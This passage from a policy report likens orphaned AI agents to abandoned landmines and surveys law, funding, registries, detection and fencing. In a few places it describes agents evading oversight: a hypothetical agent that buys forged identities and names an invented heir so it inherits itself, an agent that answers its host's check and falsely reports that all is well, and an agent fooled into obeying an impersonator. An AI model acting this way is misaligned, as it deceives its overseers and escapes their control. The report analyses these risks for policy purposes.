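Every running agent has a host, which is in the landholder's position. But the host cannot easily tell a neglected agent from a quiet one that its owner still values, and it may be unable to check without reading the customer's files. EU law forbids member states to impose a general duty on hosting companies to monitor what their customers store. A host that guesses wrong might switch off a clinic's appointment system, and even when it is right, it loses a paying customer.

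Model companies are few and easy for a regulator to find, and they can see which accounts keep sending requests. But a hundred agents may share one account, and only one of them may be abandoned. If the owner runs an open-weights model on their own server, there is no model company to ask.

The remaining option is the state. Governments outlast companies, and they can order a host to shut an agent down and protect the host from lawsuits for doing so. But they are slow, and an agent may use a server in one country, a model in another and a bank account in a third. If the state also pays, taxpayers cover costs that deployers created, and deployers have less reason to be careful.

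Amended Protocol II's way of dividing responsibility suits agents better than the Mine Ban Treaty's. The deployer would stay responsible for the agent and pay for the clean-up. The host would have to act if someone reported an abandoned agent and the deployer didn't respond, and the state would act if neither did. The weakness, as in Laos, is that the party that should pay may be unwilling or gone by the time payment is due.

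### What the law requires at the end of a system's life

Three sets of rules come closest to imposing a duty to shut down an AI system properly, but all assume that somebody is still there to do it.

The EU's AI Act puts its duties mainly on the "provider", roughly what this report calls the developer. A provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes systems already in use out of service. Abandoning a system that complies with the Act does not trigger this duty, and most of the agents in this report's examples, such as those that pay invoices or book dental appointments, would not count as high-risk.

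An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026).

A few provisions of the Act do allow for a missing provider, but the Act does not name anyone to look after the system that provider leaves behind. A deployer that discovers a serious incident and cannot reach the provider must report it to the authorities itself. National authorities can restrict or recall a dangerous system if the responsible company fails to act. Providers must keep technical documents for ten years, and each member state must decide how its authorities will get them if a provider goes bankrupt.

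The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of software and connected devices, comes closer. Manufacturers must fix security flaws throughout a support period, which must last at least five years unless people are likely to use the product for less time. They must tell buyers when that period ends and explain how to take the product out of service securely. Before a manufacturer ceases operations, it must warn the authorities and, as far as it can, the users. Most of these duties apply from December 2027.

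Such a warning would be very useful to the dentists whose booking agent came from a failing start-up, because they would know to replace the agent before its flaws went unfixed. But nobody takes over fixing them, and a fine for skipping the warning would do little to deter a start-up that has run out of money.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) advises organisations to have procedures for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely" and to decide who may deactivate a system that misbehaves. The framework is voluntary and addressed to the organisation that runs the system, so it can help a careful company but does nothing about one that has closed.

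### When the company itself goes

Character.AI, which runs chatbots that play companions and fictional characters, was once worth more than $1 billion. It announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of underage users (Futurism, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). Its chatbots mostly reply when a user writes to them, so they are not agents in the full sense, but the case shows how a court disposes of an AI service whose owner has gone bankrupt.

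The dispute was mostly about data. Attorneys general from 42 states objected to the sale of users' chats (TechSpot, 2026, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which still needs the court's approval. Character.ai says the service will keep running and user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of people under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026).

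Because Character.AI still had users, it found a buyer, and its chatbots will probably have an owner again within weeks. A failed company's least valuable agents are the ones likely to be left without an owner. American bankruptcy law lets a trustee, the official who sells off a failed company's property, abandon anything that is a burden or worth next to nothing to the creditors. A trustee could therefore abandon a forgotten agent that costs a dollar a day and earns nothing.

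In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the US Supreme Court limited a bankruptcy trustee's power to abandon property. The trustee of a bankrupt waste-oil company wanted to abandon a site that held contaminated oil in leaking containers. The court ruled that a trustee may not abandon property in breach of a state law reasonably designed to protect public health or safety from identified hazards. If a state passed such a law for AI agents, a trustee might have to shut them down before closing the estate. Without such a law, the *Midlantic* rule would not apply.

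### Bonds, insurance and a common fund

A rule that makes deployers pay needs a way to collect the money before they disappear. A 1977 law in the United States does this for coal mining. A company must post a bond before it digs, large enough for the government to restore the land if the company fails to. For mines abandoned before the law, a fee on every ton of coal produced today goes into a separate fund. The industry therefore pays for old sites that the approach of Protocol V, the treaty on explosive remnants of war, would have left to voluntary help.

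Regulators allowed some of the largest coal companies to guarantee their own bonds, and several of those companies went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016. A company's own guarantee provides no security if the company fails, and the same would be true of an AI start-up that pledged its own shares.

To compare the two methods for agents, suppose hosts run one million agents, 2 percent of them lose their owners each year, and tracing and shutting down each abandoned agent costs $150.

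Bonds: 1,000,000 × $150 = $150 million held on deposit

Fund: 20,000 × $150 = $3 million a year, or $3 per agent

The fund costs far less to run, but a careless deployer pays the same $3 as a careful one. A bond rewards the careful deployer, who gets the $150 back after shutting the agent down. But a separate bond for each agent would be impractical for a company that starts thousands a day and ends most of them within minutes. It would make more sense to require one bond per customer account, based on how much the account's agents can spend or access.

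Insurance would cover the harm an agent does as well as the cost of closing it. Insurers could also insist on a named owner and a working off switch before they sold a policy. But a policy lasts only while somebody pays the premium, and an abandoned agent no longer has an owner to pay it. So the deployer would have to pay in advance for cover that continues after the agent's planned end. That cover is hard to price because nobody counts how many agents lose their owners or how much harm they do.

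### An heir for every agent

Instead of being shut down with money from a bond, an abandoned agent can pass to an heir, who becomes its new owner. In Hu and Fangting's design fiction, an imaginary standard called ERC-42424 requires every agent on a blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. They reject ending the agent because a blockchain has no off switch for an heir to use, and they reject letting agents go free because nobody would then answer for them.

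The standard has three functions. The first lets an owner name an heir and change the choice at any time. The second lets the heir claim the agent within a fixed period if the owner dies or loses the key. The third starts a vote to pick a new owner if no heir comes forward, or if the owner was an online collective that can no longer get enough voters. Only people whose identity the system has checked can vote. If too few do, the agent passes to a commons with its own rules, much as the property of someone who dies without heirs passes to the state. An existing standard, ERC-7878, already lets people leave digital tokens in a will.

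Hu and Fangting then criticize their own scheme, beginning with its need for proof of death. Attackers could bribe the people who certify deaths to declare a living owner dead, so that the system itself carries out the theft. They could also hide a real death and keep collecting the agent's income. The worst possibility is murder, because a contract that hands over a valuable agent when a named person dies rewards killing that person.

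They answer these attacks with more checks. Several independent certifiers would have to agree and would lose money if they lied. Owners could cancel a false report by proving they were alive, and transfers would take long enough for someone to object. Each check adds an institution, such as a registrar or a court, to a system designed to work without them.

In the last attack, the agent buys identity credentials on a grey market, hires people online to pass the fingerprint or face checks, and names a human heir who does not exist. When its owner dies, the agent passes to this invented heir and so in effect inherits itself, with every form in the registry correct. Hu and Fangting see no final defence, because forgers would answer any stronger identity check with a better forgery. They worked out both sides' moves in dialogue with language models, so the moves are imagined, but each relies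 on something criminals already do, such as buying identities or paying strangers for small tasks.

Life insurance also creates an incentive to murder, and societies have lived with it for centuries by investigating suspicious deaths and refusing to pay killers. That makes the incentive here somewhat less worrying, but the blockchain version is worse than life insurance because an heir could stay anonymous and no court could take the agent back.

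The idea looks much more practical outside blockchains. A company knows when an employee leaves, so its personnel records can serve as the death registry, and a manager can be the heir. The paper leaves open whether an heir may refuse an agent. Amended Protocol II suggests that an heir may, because it allows a handover only to forces that accept responsibility for the minefield. If nobody accepts the agent, the company can turn it off, because it runs on the company's server.

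## Recording and finding what was left behind

Nobody can switch off an abandoned agent, or hand it to an heir, without knowing that it exists and where it runs. Deminers face the same problem. The treaties require armies to record what they lay or leave behind, and the state that controls the land to search for anything not recorded.

### What an army must write down

Article 9 of the United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) requires the parties to a conflict to record all information about their minefields, mines and booby-traps. Under the protocol's technical annex, the record must give the minefield's position relative to at least two reference points and show its edges on a map or diagram. It must also list the type and number of mines, how the soldiers laid them, the fuze, the mines' lifetime, the date and time of laying, and any device that sets a mine off if someone tampers with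 it. Where feasible, it must show every mine, although for mines in rows the position of the row is enough. Each booby-trap needs its own entry, including how it works.

An army must keep copies of its mine records at a level of command high enough to protect them, because a record held only by the unit that laid the mines can be lost with that unit. After the fighting, each side must give the other side and the UN Secretary-General its records of mines in territory it no longer controls. While one side's troops are still in the other's territory, either side may withhold records for security reasons.

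Protocol V, on unexploded and abandoned munitions, requires less. Article 4 requires the parties to record what they fired or abandoned only "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable", and to release that information subject to their "legitimate security interests". For fired munitions, the voluntary technical annex suggests recording the target areas, the approximate number and type, and the general location of known and probable duds. The rule is probably looser partly because soldiers know where they lay mines, but gunners know only where they aimed.

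States have never agreed on a format for these records, according to GICHD's *Mine Action and the Implementation of CCW Protocol V* (2008). It also reports that information systems too often fail because their operators lack training and do not understand how much accuracy matters.

### What states must publish about mine designs

Article 7 of the Mine Ban Treaty requires each member to report to the UN Secretary-General within 180 days of joining and to update the report by 30 April every year. The report must give the location of all areas that contain or may contain anti-personnel mines, with as much detail as possible on the type, number and age of the mines.

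Article 7(1)(h) requires a state to describe the design of each type of mine it has produced, as far as it knows it, and of each type it still owns, which minefield records do not do. The description must include at least the dimensions, fuze, explosive content, metal content and colour photographs. Deminers can use the metal content to judge whether a detector is likely to pick the mine up, and the photographs to recognise it. One description is useful in every country where that mine turns up, even if the army that laid it kept no records.

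Amended Protocol II also bans anti-personnel mines that give a weaker signal than 8 grams of iron on an ordinary mine detector, which rules out designs made almost entirely of plastic.

An equivalent of Article 7(1)(h) for agents would take little work. For each product, the developer would publish the names of its files and running programs, the network connections it opens, the scheduled jobs it creates, where it stores its memory, and how to remove all of it. One sheet would cover every copy, including those the developer never knew about, like the student's. Much of this is already public for OpenClaw because it is open source. Developers of closed products have less reason to publish it, so a rule would matter most for them.

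### How survey works

Deminers need more than a good record to find mines, so the International Mine Action Standards, which the UN issues and national authorities adapt, set out a search in stages. Each stage costs more than the one before. Slides by GICHD (2013) rate the cost from one dollar sign for a desk assessment to four for clearance.

The desk assessment collects existing information, such as minefield records, military maps, hospital reports of blast injuries and the files of earlier clearance teams. In the non-technical survey, people then visit the area, staying on safe ground. They interview farmers, herders, former soldiers and the families of accident victims, and look for craters, trenches, old fencing or animal carcasses. The survey's purpose, according to GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, is to establish whether there is evidence of a hazard, what type it is and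 how far it extends, "without physical intervention or use of clearance assets".

The surveyors sort the land by the strength of the evidence. Indirect evidence, such as a fertile field that nobody farms or a former soldier's vague memory of laying mines near a river, makes it a suspected hazardous area. Direct evidence, such as a visible mine or an accident at a known spot, makes it a confirmed hazardous area.

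In a technical survey, trained teams enter the area with detectors, dogs or machines, usually along lanes, to find out whether it holds explosives and how far they extend. Deminers then search only the land that surveys haven't ruled out. Land counts as "cancelled" if a non-technical survey removes the suspicion, "reduced" if a technical survey does, and "cleared" only if deminers have searched it in full. All three go back to the community as released land.

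Releasing land that nobody has searched takes clear rules. IMAS's *Technical Note 07.11/03* calls on each country to describe the criteria for cancelling or reducing land "specifically and clearly". *CMAS 15 Land Release*, from Cambodia's mine action authority (CMAA), describes an early rule of this kind, a 2006 policy that reclassified suspected land if people were using it again and there was no current evidence of a threat. Cambodia later replaced the policy because it did too little to direct deminers to land where surveyors had confirmed a threat.

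### How much suspected land turns out to be clear

A 2004 study of 15 clearance programmes, cited in GICHD (2011), found that only 2 percent of the 292 square kilometres they had physically cleared was contaminated. That finding did much to justify the present emphasis on survey. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty released 1,115 square kilometres in 2024, 80 percent of it through non-technical survey, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

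The share varies widely between countries. The figures below give the area, in square kilometres, of land suspected or confirmed to hold cluster munitions and released by two countries in 2025. They come from Mine Action Review's *Clearing CMR 2026 Ukraine* (2026) and its companion chapter on Cambodia.

| | Cancelled by non-technical survey | Reduced by technical survey | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
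| Ukraine | 98.39 | 10.96 | 4.19 |
| Cambodia | 4.11 | 6.96 | 65.47 |

Ukraine released 87 percent of the land without anyone entering it, and Cambodia 5 percent. Ukraine's cancellations jumped because it adapted its guidelines and its authorities became readier to accept cancellation, so the figure partly reflects a change of policy. In Cambodia, teams destroyed about 4,800 bomblets during survey and clearance, or 74 for each square kilometre cleared. The proportion of suspected land that turns out to be clear depends as much on how generously somebody drew the boundaries as on what is in the ground. GICHD similarly criticises surveys that rely only on local opinion for the size of a suspected area, because local opinion can greatly exaggerate it.

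Surveys also miss mined land. Recorded contamination grew in seven member states in 2024 because teams found mined areas that nobody had known about. Algeria found previously unknown mined areas after it had declared clearance complete, according to Mine Action Review's *SRAAP Results of 2025 monitoring relating to survey and clearance*. GICHD reports that teams in Kosovo removed only the munitions visible on the surface and kept poor records of their work. Local people tend to treat land cleared this way as safe.

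### The American bombing records

The air war over Laos, Vietnam and Cambodia is the best test of how well a user state's records can guide survey. The US military recorded the dates, aircraft, munitions and target coordinates of its missions in computer databases. In 2000 President Bill Clinton released the data to help the three countries find unexploded bombs.

The data helped with the desk assessment by showing which districts the aircraft had hit hardest and where they had dropped cluster bombs. Survey teams could then choose which villages to visit first and knew what they might find there.

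The bombing logs could not show where the duds lay. A coordinate marks where a crew aimed, or reported aiming, and a cluster bomb scatters hundreds of bomblets as it falls. The logs don't record which bomblets failed to explode, and in the decades since, villagers have moved many and sold others for scrap. The logs also leave out shells and grenades from the ground war. Survey teams in Laos and in Vietnam's Quang Tri province therefore rely on bomblets that people have found. They divide the ground around each one into small squares and search outwards until they find no more.

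Some records were also false. When American bombers began secretly attacking Cambodia in 1969, the Air Force filed reports that placed the strikes in South Vietnam. Records made in good faith can also mislead. Taylor Owen and Ben Kiernan, in *Bombs Over Cambodia* (2006), used the released data to put the total dropped on Cambodia at more than 2.7 million tons. After other researchers examined the database, Owen and Kiernan returned to the older figure of roughly 500,000 tons.

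The military kept these logs to manage an air campaign, and they only happened to be useful to deminers. The records that exist for AI agents were also made for other purposes. A cloud bill, for example, shows that a server ran all month and what it cost, but not what the agent on it was doing or whether anyone still wanted it done.

### A record for an abandoned agent

Protocol V's technical annex has a separate list for abandoned munitions, and that list needs few changes to apply to agents. The example in the table is the invoice-paying agent from earlier in this report, whose bookkeeper has left. All its details are invented.

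| Protocol V entry | Entry for an agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Host and account | One virtual server, in the firm's account with a cloud provider |
| Approximate number at each site | Running copies on each host | One running, one stopped test copy |
| Types | Agent software and model, with versions | Version 3.2, set to use the newest model available |
| Method of identification | Agent identifier, program names, addresses it writes from | Writes from the invoices mailbox |
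| Type and method of packing | Where its program, memory and backups are stored | Text files on the server, plus a nightly backup |
| State of readiness | Live credentials and schedules | Mailbox token that renews itself, bank credential valid to 2028, timer set for 7 a.m. |
| Known booby-traps | Systems that break on shutdown | The payroll program reads the agent's log every Friday and stops if it is missing |
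| Method of safe disposal | Shutdown procedure | Give payroll another source, stop the timer, revoke the bank credential, then the token, then delete the server and backup |

The last row comes from the annex's list for fired munitions. The list for abandoned munitions doesn't include a disposal method, but the record for an agent needs one because the person who finds the agent may not know what depends on it.

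The comparison with booby-traps is loose, because soldiers plant traps on purpose and know where they are, while dependence on an agent usually grows by accident. For example, someone in payroll may start relying on an agent's log file without telling anyone. The annex covers only traps "known to be present", and an empty entry on an agent's record would likewise prove very little about whether anyone depends on the agent.

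The readiness entry should name each credential without containing it, so that someone who steals the record doesn't also get the credentials. Even a list of names would help an attacker, so access to it should be limited, much as the treaties let armies protect their security interests.

Deciding when to write the record is the hardest part. Protocol V is written for an army that has to leave a depot behind and knows it is doing so, but few people know the day they abandon an agent. The bookkeeper leaves the firm and forgets the timer, and the student stops logging in, so nobody writes a record at that point. Amended Protocol II is a better model because its record includes the date and time of laying, so it has to begin when the soldiers lay the mines. A deployer would likewise fill in the agent's record on the day the agent starts and update it with each new tool or model. The firm should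 keep a copy that stays with it when the bookkeeper leaves.

### Identifiers and registries

A record helps an outsider only if something links it to the agent they have encountered. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, which people dealing with it could use to look up related information, such as its safety certifications. They wanted to address, among other problems, that people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and a different group of colleagues added identity binding, a way of tying an agent's actions to a person or company legally responsible for them.

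Several working schemes for identifying agents followed. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, released in April 2025, has each agent publish an "agent card", a small file giving its name, its provider and what it can do. A month later Microsoft announced Entra Agent ID, which gives an agent a human sponsor and its own entry in the directory where a company keeps its employees' accounts. ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, went live in January 2026. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began asking how organisations should identify agents and control what they may do.

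These schemes differ in how useful they would be after an owner disappears. The company directory works best, because the company also knows when the sponsor leaves. An agent card names a provider, which may have gone bankrupt. The blockchain registry lists whoever controls a particular wallet as the agent's owner, so if that person dies, it goes on listing them.

The larger problem is coverage, because only deployers who take the trouble get identifiers, and those who don't bother are probably also less careful about shutting agents down. Mine law could avoid this by requiring manufacturers to put detectable metal in mines. A developer could similarly make its software register each installation when it starts, but anyone running an open-source agent can delete that step. Services such as banks and email providers have more leverage. If they refused unidentified agents, deployers would need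 identifiers to get much work out of their agents. This would harm people with good reasons for privacy, and an agent that logs in with its owner's password would still pass as a person.

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk systems, with a field showing whether each is still on the market, out of service or recalled. It lists products rather than the individual copies still running, so the entry for a hospital triage system would not show which hospitals had forgotten to turn it off.

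### Catalogues and company inventories

The AI Agent Index is the closest equivalent for agents to the reporting required by Article 7(1)(h). Its first edition, in early 2025, documented 67 systems from public information. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), by Leon Staufer and colleagues, examined 30 prominent agents in more depth. Developers described what their agents could do far more readily than how they had tested them, and for 25 of the 30 agents they disclosed no results from internal safety tests. Several products had no documented way to stop a running agent. This would be the first problem for an abandonment record, because its last row, on how to stop the agent, would have to be left blank.

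The index covers thirty products, a small share of those on sale, and leaves out agents that people build for themselves. It also lists each product only once, even if thousands of people have installed it.

Companies count actual agents, usually by combining several lists. The identity system shows which programs hold tokens, the cloud bill shows which servers the company is paying for, and network logs show which machines contact a model company. Each list misses some agents, and an agent that an employee runs at home with a work password appears on none of them, though its activity may be recorded under the employee's name.

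Two imperfect lists can still give an estimate of what both have missed. Biologists use the method to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the token list shows 120 agents, the network logs show 90, and 60 appear on both:

Estimated total = 120 × 90 ÷ 60 = 180

The two lists contain 120 + 90 − 60 = 150 different agents, so about 30 are on neither. The formula assumes that an agent on one list is no more likely to be on the other. That is doubtful here, since well-documented deployments tend to be on both lists and secret ones on neither, so the number missing is probably higher than 30. Mine surveyors make a similar but cruder check. GICHD describes teams visiting a sample of communities thought to be clear to see whether the survey missed any contamination.

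### Scanning the internet

Scans can find some agents. Companies such as Censys send a short message to addresses across the internet and record any replies. Censys counted 21,639 exposed OpenClaw installations on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. In February the security company SecurityScorecard reported 40,214 installations at 28,663 different addresses, so the total depends heavily on whether a scanner counts installations or addresses.

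A scan finds badly configured OpenClaw installations but misses those with the default settings, which accept connections only from the machine they run on. Some of the replies may also come from decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The count is therefore too low for agents in general and may be slightly too high for exposed ones.

Repeated scans can show which machines stay online, which a single scan can't. SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, worked with Censys to track machines running Ollama, a program that lets people run open-weights models on their own computers. Over 293 days they saw about 175,000 such machines in 130 countries, but only around 23,000 kept reappearing. The others came and went, as home computers do. An orphaned agent's rented server would probably keep reappearing, as would every well-run server.

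A scan cannot show whether an agent still has an owner. An out-of-date version number is a hint that it has been abandoned, just as a fertile field that nobody farms is a hint that it may be mined. To learn more, an investigator would have to log in, which in most countries is a crime without permission, even if the system is unsecured. The host or a court can authorize access, so the equivalent of a technical survey has to go through them.

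### Two different searches

Mines stay where they were laid, except for the few that floods and landslides move, so a surveyor can divide a district into squares, finish one and never return to it. Most of the work is searching the ground. Deminers cleared 162.88 square kilometres of mined land in 2025 and destroyed 115,453 anti-personnel mines, according to MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026). That is about one mine for every 1,400 square metres, an area larger than five tennis courts.

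An investigator at a desk can check millions of addresses for agents in a day. But there is no complete map of the places where an agent could run, and an address that was empty yesterday may hold one today. An agent may also move to a new server, and identical copies of it may run elsewhere. The main difficulty is that an agent looks like ordinary software. One that runs every 30 minutes and calls a model sends the same kind of traffic whether its owner reads the results daily or has died.

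Rarity makes this worse. Suppose hosts run one million agents, 2 percent of them orphaned, and a host has a test that flags 90 percent of the orphans and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest:

Orphans flagged: 20,000 × 0.9 = 18,000

Others flagged: 980,000 × 0.1 = 98,000

Of the flagged agents, 16 percent are orphans, so a host that shut them all down would cut off five working agents for each abandoned one. If the host first emails every flagged customer and 95 percent of those with a working agent reply, 4,900 working agents remain on the list with the 18,000 orphans, and the orphans' share rises to 79 percent. The emails serve the same purpose as a non-technical survey of land, and they cost about as little compared with the next step.

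Unlike minefield clearance, the method carries a risk that an agent with access to its owner's mailbox will answer the email itself and report that everything is fine. The host would have to ask for something the agent cannot supply, such as a phone call or a fresh login with the owner's device.

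## Marking, fencing and warning

A minefield may take decades to clear after it is found. Article 5(2) of the Mine Ban Treaty requires each member, as soon as possible, to mark the edges of its mined areas, monitor them and protect them by "fencing or other means" so that civilians stay out. The duty lasts until every anti-personnel mine inside has been destroyed.

A sign warns people but lets them decide whether to enter, while a fence blocks them whether or not they understand the danger. Both decay, so somebody has to keep checking them.

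### What the treaties require

The Mine Ban Treaty takes its minimum standard for marking from the United Nations' Amended Protocol II. Signs must be red or orange triangles or squares with a yellow reflecting border. Squares must be at least 15 centimetres a side. The sign should carry the word "mines" in the local language and in one of the convention's six official languages, along with a danger symbol that local people recognise. Signs must be close enough together that a civilian approaching from any direction can see one.

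For anti-personnel mines that do not destroy or deactivate themselves, the protocol also requires a fence or similar barrier and soldiers to watch the area. Forces that capture the ground must keep up these protections as far as feasible. Mines that throw fragments in a narrow arc, such as the American Claymore, may go unfenced for up to 72 hours if the unit that placed them stays nearby and keeps civilians away.

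Mines made since the protocol took effect must also carry a label showing the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number. The label identifies the maker but not the army that laid the mine, much as a version number identifies an agent's developer but not its deployer.

The technical annex to the United Nations' Protocol V recommends marking areas that contain shells and other explosive remnants of war with durable, legible signs that show which side of the boundary is safe. It also calls for "an appropriate structure" to monitor and maintain the markings. The annex is voluntary, and its recommendation on maintenance is probably the most neglected, because donors prefer paying for new signs to paying for old ones to be repainted.

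### How marking fails

In the 1970s the Rhodesian army laid an estimated 1.5 to 3 million mines along the borders of what is now Zimbabwe. It put up fences and warning signs, and handed its minefield records to the new Zimbabwean army in 1980. By the 1990s most of the fences and signs had gone, according to the historian Rupiah, while only a tenth of the minefields had been cleared. People had stolen some of the signs. NewsDay's *Landmine menace still alive in Zim* describes others that had rusted until nobody could read them. Older villagers had avoided the land because they remembered the war, but a growing population needed new fields and began to farm it.

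Warning signs don't keep animals out of minefields. In the border district of Rushinga, vivid signs in English and Shona mark the danger, but livestock still wander past them and set off mines, according to Masiyiwa's *Old Land Mines Threaten Farmers and Livestock in Eastern Zimbabwe*. In The Herald's *Landmines still haunt Mukumbura*, residents ask the government for a fence if it cannot clear the land yet. They had been using a road as the boundary, but animals could not understand it. Mines have reportedly killed more than 120,000 cattle and killed or injured 1,500 to 1,700 people in Zimbabwe since 1980.

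Some people enter mined land knowing what is there. HALO Trust's *One village, two minefields* describes Angela, whose house is less than 50 metres from a minefield that covers much of her farmland. Leaving that land unfarmed costs the family about $100 a year, and households there earn around $60 a month. Her husband makes a six-hour trek through the minefield to Mozambique to sell what they do grow.

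Kenias Chihumo, a farmer now aged 83, stepped on a mine in 1988 on the riverbank where he gardened and fetched water, and on another at the same spot in 2001 (Gonye, 2026, *Lives on landmines*). He has lost both legs. By 2001 he already knew the place was dangerous, so a sign would have given him no new information. A well somewhere else might have helped him more. Landmine Monitor likewise lists economic necessity among the main reasons that men and boys are the most exposed to mines.

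In the Falkland Islands, by contrast, British forces maintained the fences around the Argentine minefields for decades, and the mines never injured a civilian. The islands also had only a few thousand people and plenty of other grazing land, so hardly anyone had a reason to enter the minefields.

### What risk education achieves

Risk education teaches people who live near explosives to recognise them, keep away and report them. GICHD's *Measuring the Results of Explosive Ordnance Risk Education (EORE)* (2021) reports that operators mostly count sessions and people trained, which measures how much training took place rather than its effect. The report identified few evaluations of longer-term effect.

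The most informative evaluation comes from Afghanistan in 1997 and 1998. Surveyors visited 86 randomly chosen clusters of 100 to 120 households and asked about injuries, attitudes and exposure to two kinds of risk education. These were the BBC radio soap opera *New Home New Life* and direct training, mostly lectures in villages.

*Epidemiological geomatics in evaluation of mine risk education in Afghanistan* (Andersson and Mitchell, 2006) reports favourable results for the soap opera. Among urban survivors of accidents after 1994, 3 of 14 listeners had injuries to the hands and arms, which usually come from handling a device, compared with 11 of 16 non-listeners. Listeners were also less likely to approve of risky behaviour, such as searching mined land for scrap metal.

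In areas with direct training about mines, 11.3 percent of people reported risky attitudes or practices, compared with 6.9 percent elsewhere, and hand and arm injuries rose after the training began. Andersson and Mitchell suggest that deminers did much of the teaching and taught what they knew, such as where the detonator sits, which gave people the confidence to tamper with mines. The programme later shifted from describing mines to teaching people how to behave around them.

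The Afghan study is observational, so people who chose to listen to the radio may have been more careful anyway, and trainers may have gone to places where people already took more risks. The researchers checked more than 70 other factors, and none accounted for the results. The injury finding is still based on only 30 survivors.

A 2012 survey in rural Colombia found no sign that risk education made people behave more safely around grenades. Of the 928 adults interviewed, 14 percent had received any. *Risk factors for unsafe behaviors toward grenades among rural populations* (Boyd, Becknell and colleagues, 2018) reports that about a quarter of the adults who had come across a grenade had done something unsafe with it. Those with risk education had 1.6 times the odds of doing so, though the difference could be due to chance. People who worked outdoors had 1.7 times the odds, a statistically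 significant difference. The survey counted putting up a makeshift sign, such as a branch cross, as unsafe, presumably because it keeps a person near the grenade. Some of the people it counted as behaving unsafely were therefore trying to warn others.

Case-control studies compare people who have had accidents with similar people who have not, by asking both groups whether they had risk education beforehand. Keeley, in *Measuring the Efficacy of EORE*, reports two, in Cambodia in 2020 and in Laos in 2023. Both found that casualties were less likely to have had risk education, but the Cambodian sample was too small for statistical significance. The method relies on people's memory and leaves out those who died.

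Together, the studies indicate that risk education can probably reduce accidents, and show fairly clearly that the wrong kind can cause them. A notice about an abandoned agent should therefore tell people what to do, such as whom to call and which payments to stop, before it explains how the agent works. A clerk who knows just enough to delete the agent's files might leave its bank credential active.

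### Labels on agents

Signs can stand along the edge of a minefield, but an agent's label has to be attached to every email, forum post and order it sends. The label also has to be readable by software, because the recipient may be a payment system or another agent.

The closest legal duty is in Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Developers must design AI systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are using AI, unless this is obvious. Developers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must also mark the output in a form that machines can detect. The July 2026 amendment gave developers of these systems until 2 December 2026 to start marking output if the systems were already on the market. Article 50 also covers free open-source systems.

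Because the Article 50 duty concerns design, a disclosure built into an agent can keep appearing after its developer and owner have gone, as the stamp on a mine does. But a supplier who receives an email from the invoice agent may learn only that software wrote it. Article 50 does not require the disclosure to include who is responsible for the agent or the fact that the bookkeeper left a year ago.

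The agent identifiers described earlier could carry both, along with an end-of-support date. But people can delete such a label, just as people stole Zimbabwe's signs, or copy one from a respectable agent. Digital signatures deal with the copying. The issuer uses a secret key to compute a code from the label's contents, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the label is genuine and unaltered. Signatures don't prevent deletion, so a missing label has to count as a warning.

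A signature proves which agent sent a message but not that anyone is looking after that agent, because an abandoned agent that still holds its own key will keep signing its messages correctly.

Software also has to check the right part of a label. In the *Agents of Chaos* experiments, a researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent detected the impersonation in a channel where it could compare account numbers, but in a new private channel it accepted the name and followed his instructions.

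### Lists of unsupported products

Governments already publish warnings about devices that their makers no longer support. In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered federal civilian agencies to remove unsupported "edge devices", the routers, firewalls and similar equipment that connect a network to the internet. Attackers favour these devices because nobody fixes their flaws any more. CISA compiled a list of them and gave agencies three months to report any they owned and a year to remove them. Agencies have 18 months to remove unsupported edge devices that are not on the list.

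The order combines a warning with a deadline, and it works because the agencies still exist and have to obey. A private company can ignore it. A similar list for agents could name products that their developers no longer support, such as the dentists' booking agent, and a professional body could require its members to check the list.

However, such a list would miss most of the other orphaned agents in this report. Like the EU's database of high-risk systems, it covers products rather than individual copies, and the invoice agent may run the latest version of a fully supported product. If the product is still supported but the agent's owner is gone, somebody has to list the individual agent.

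### Blocks as fences

Websites have both signs and fences for bots. A file called robots.txt lists the pages that bots should leave alone, but a bot's maker can ignore it. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which carries traffic for millions of websites, began blocking AI crawlers from new customers' sites unless the owner allows them in. This also stops bots that ignore robots.txt, if Cloudflare recognises them.

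Email has the best-developed system for sharing blocks. The receiving server looks up the sender's address in a shared blocklist and can refuse the message if the address is there. A new entry can take effect within minutes on every server that uses the list, far faster than anyone could fence a field, but it does nothing for servers that use a different list or none. The agent may also get a new address, and blocking an address that several customers share cuts off all of them.

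Unlike a minefield fence, which surrounds the hazard, these blocks protect possible victims one service at a time. Only the host can fence in the agent itself, by cutting off all its network connections while leaving the machine and files intact. That stops it from sending emails or payments, and the host can reverse it in minutes if an owner turns up. It is the best interim measure for an agent whose status is uncertain, because a mistake interrupts the customer's service but doesn't destroy their data. Permanent shutdown can wait until someone has looked at what the agent does.

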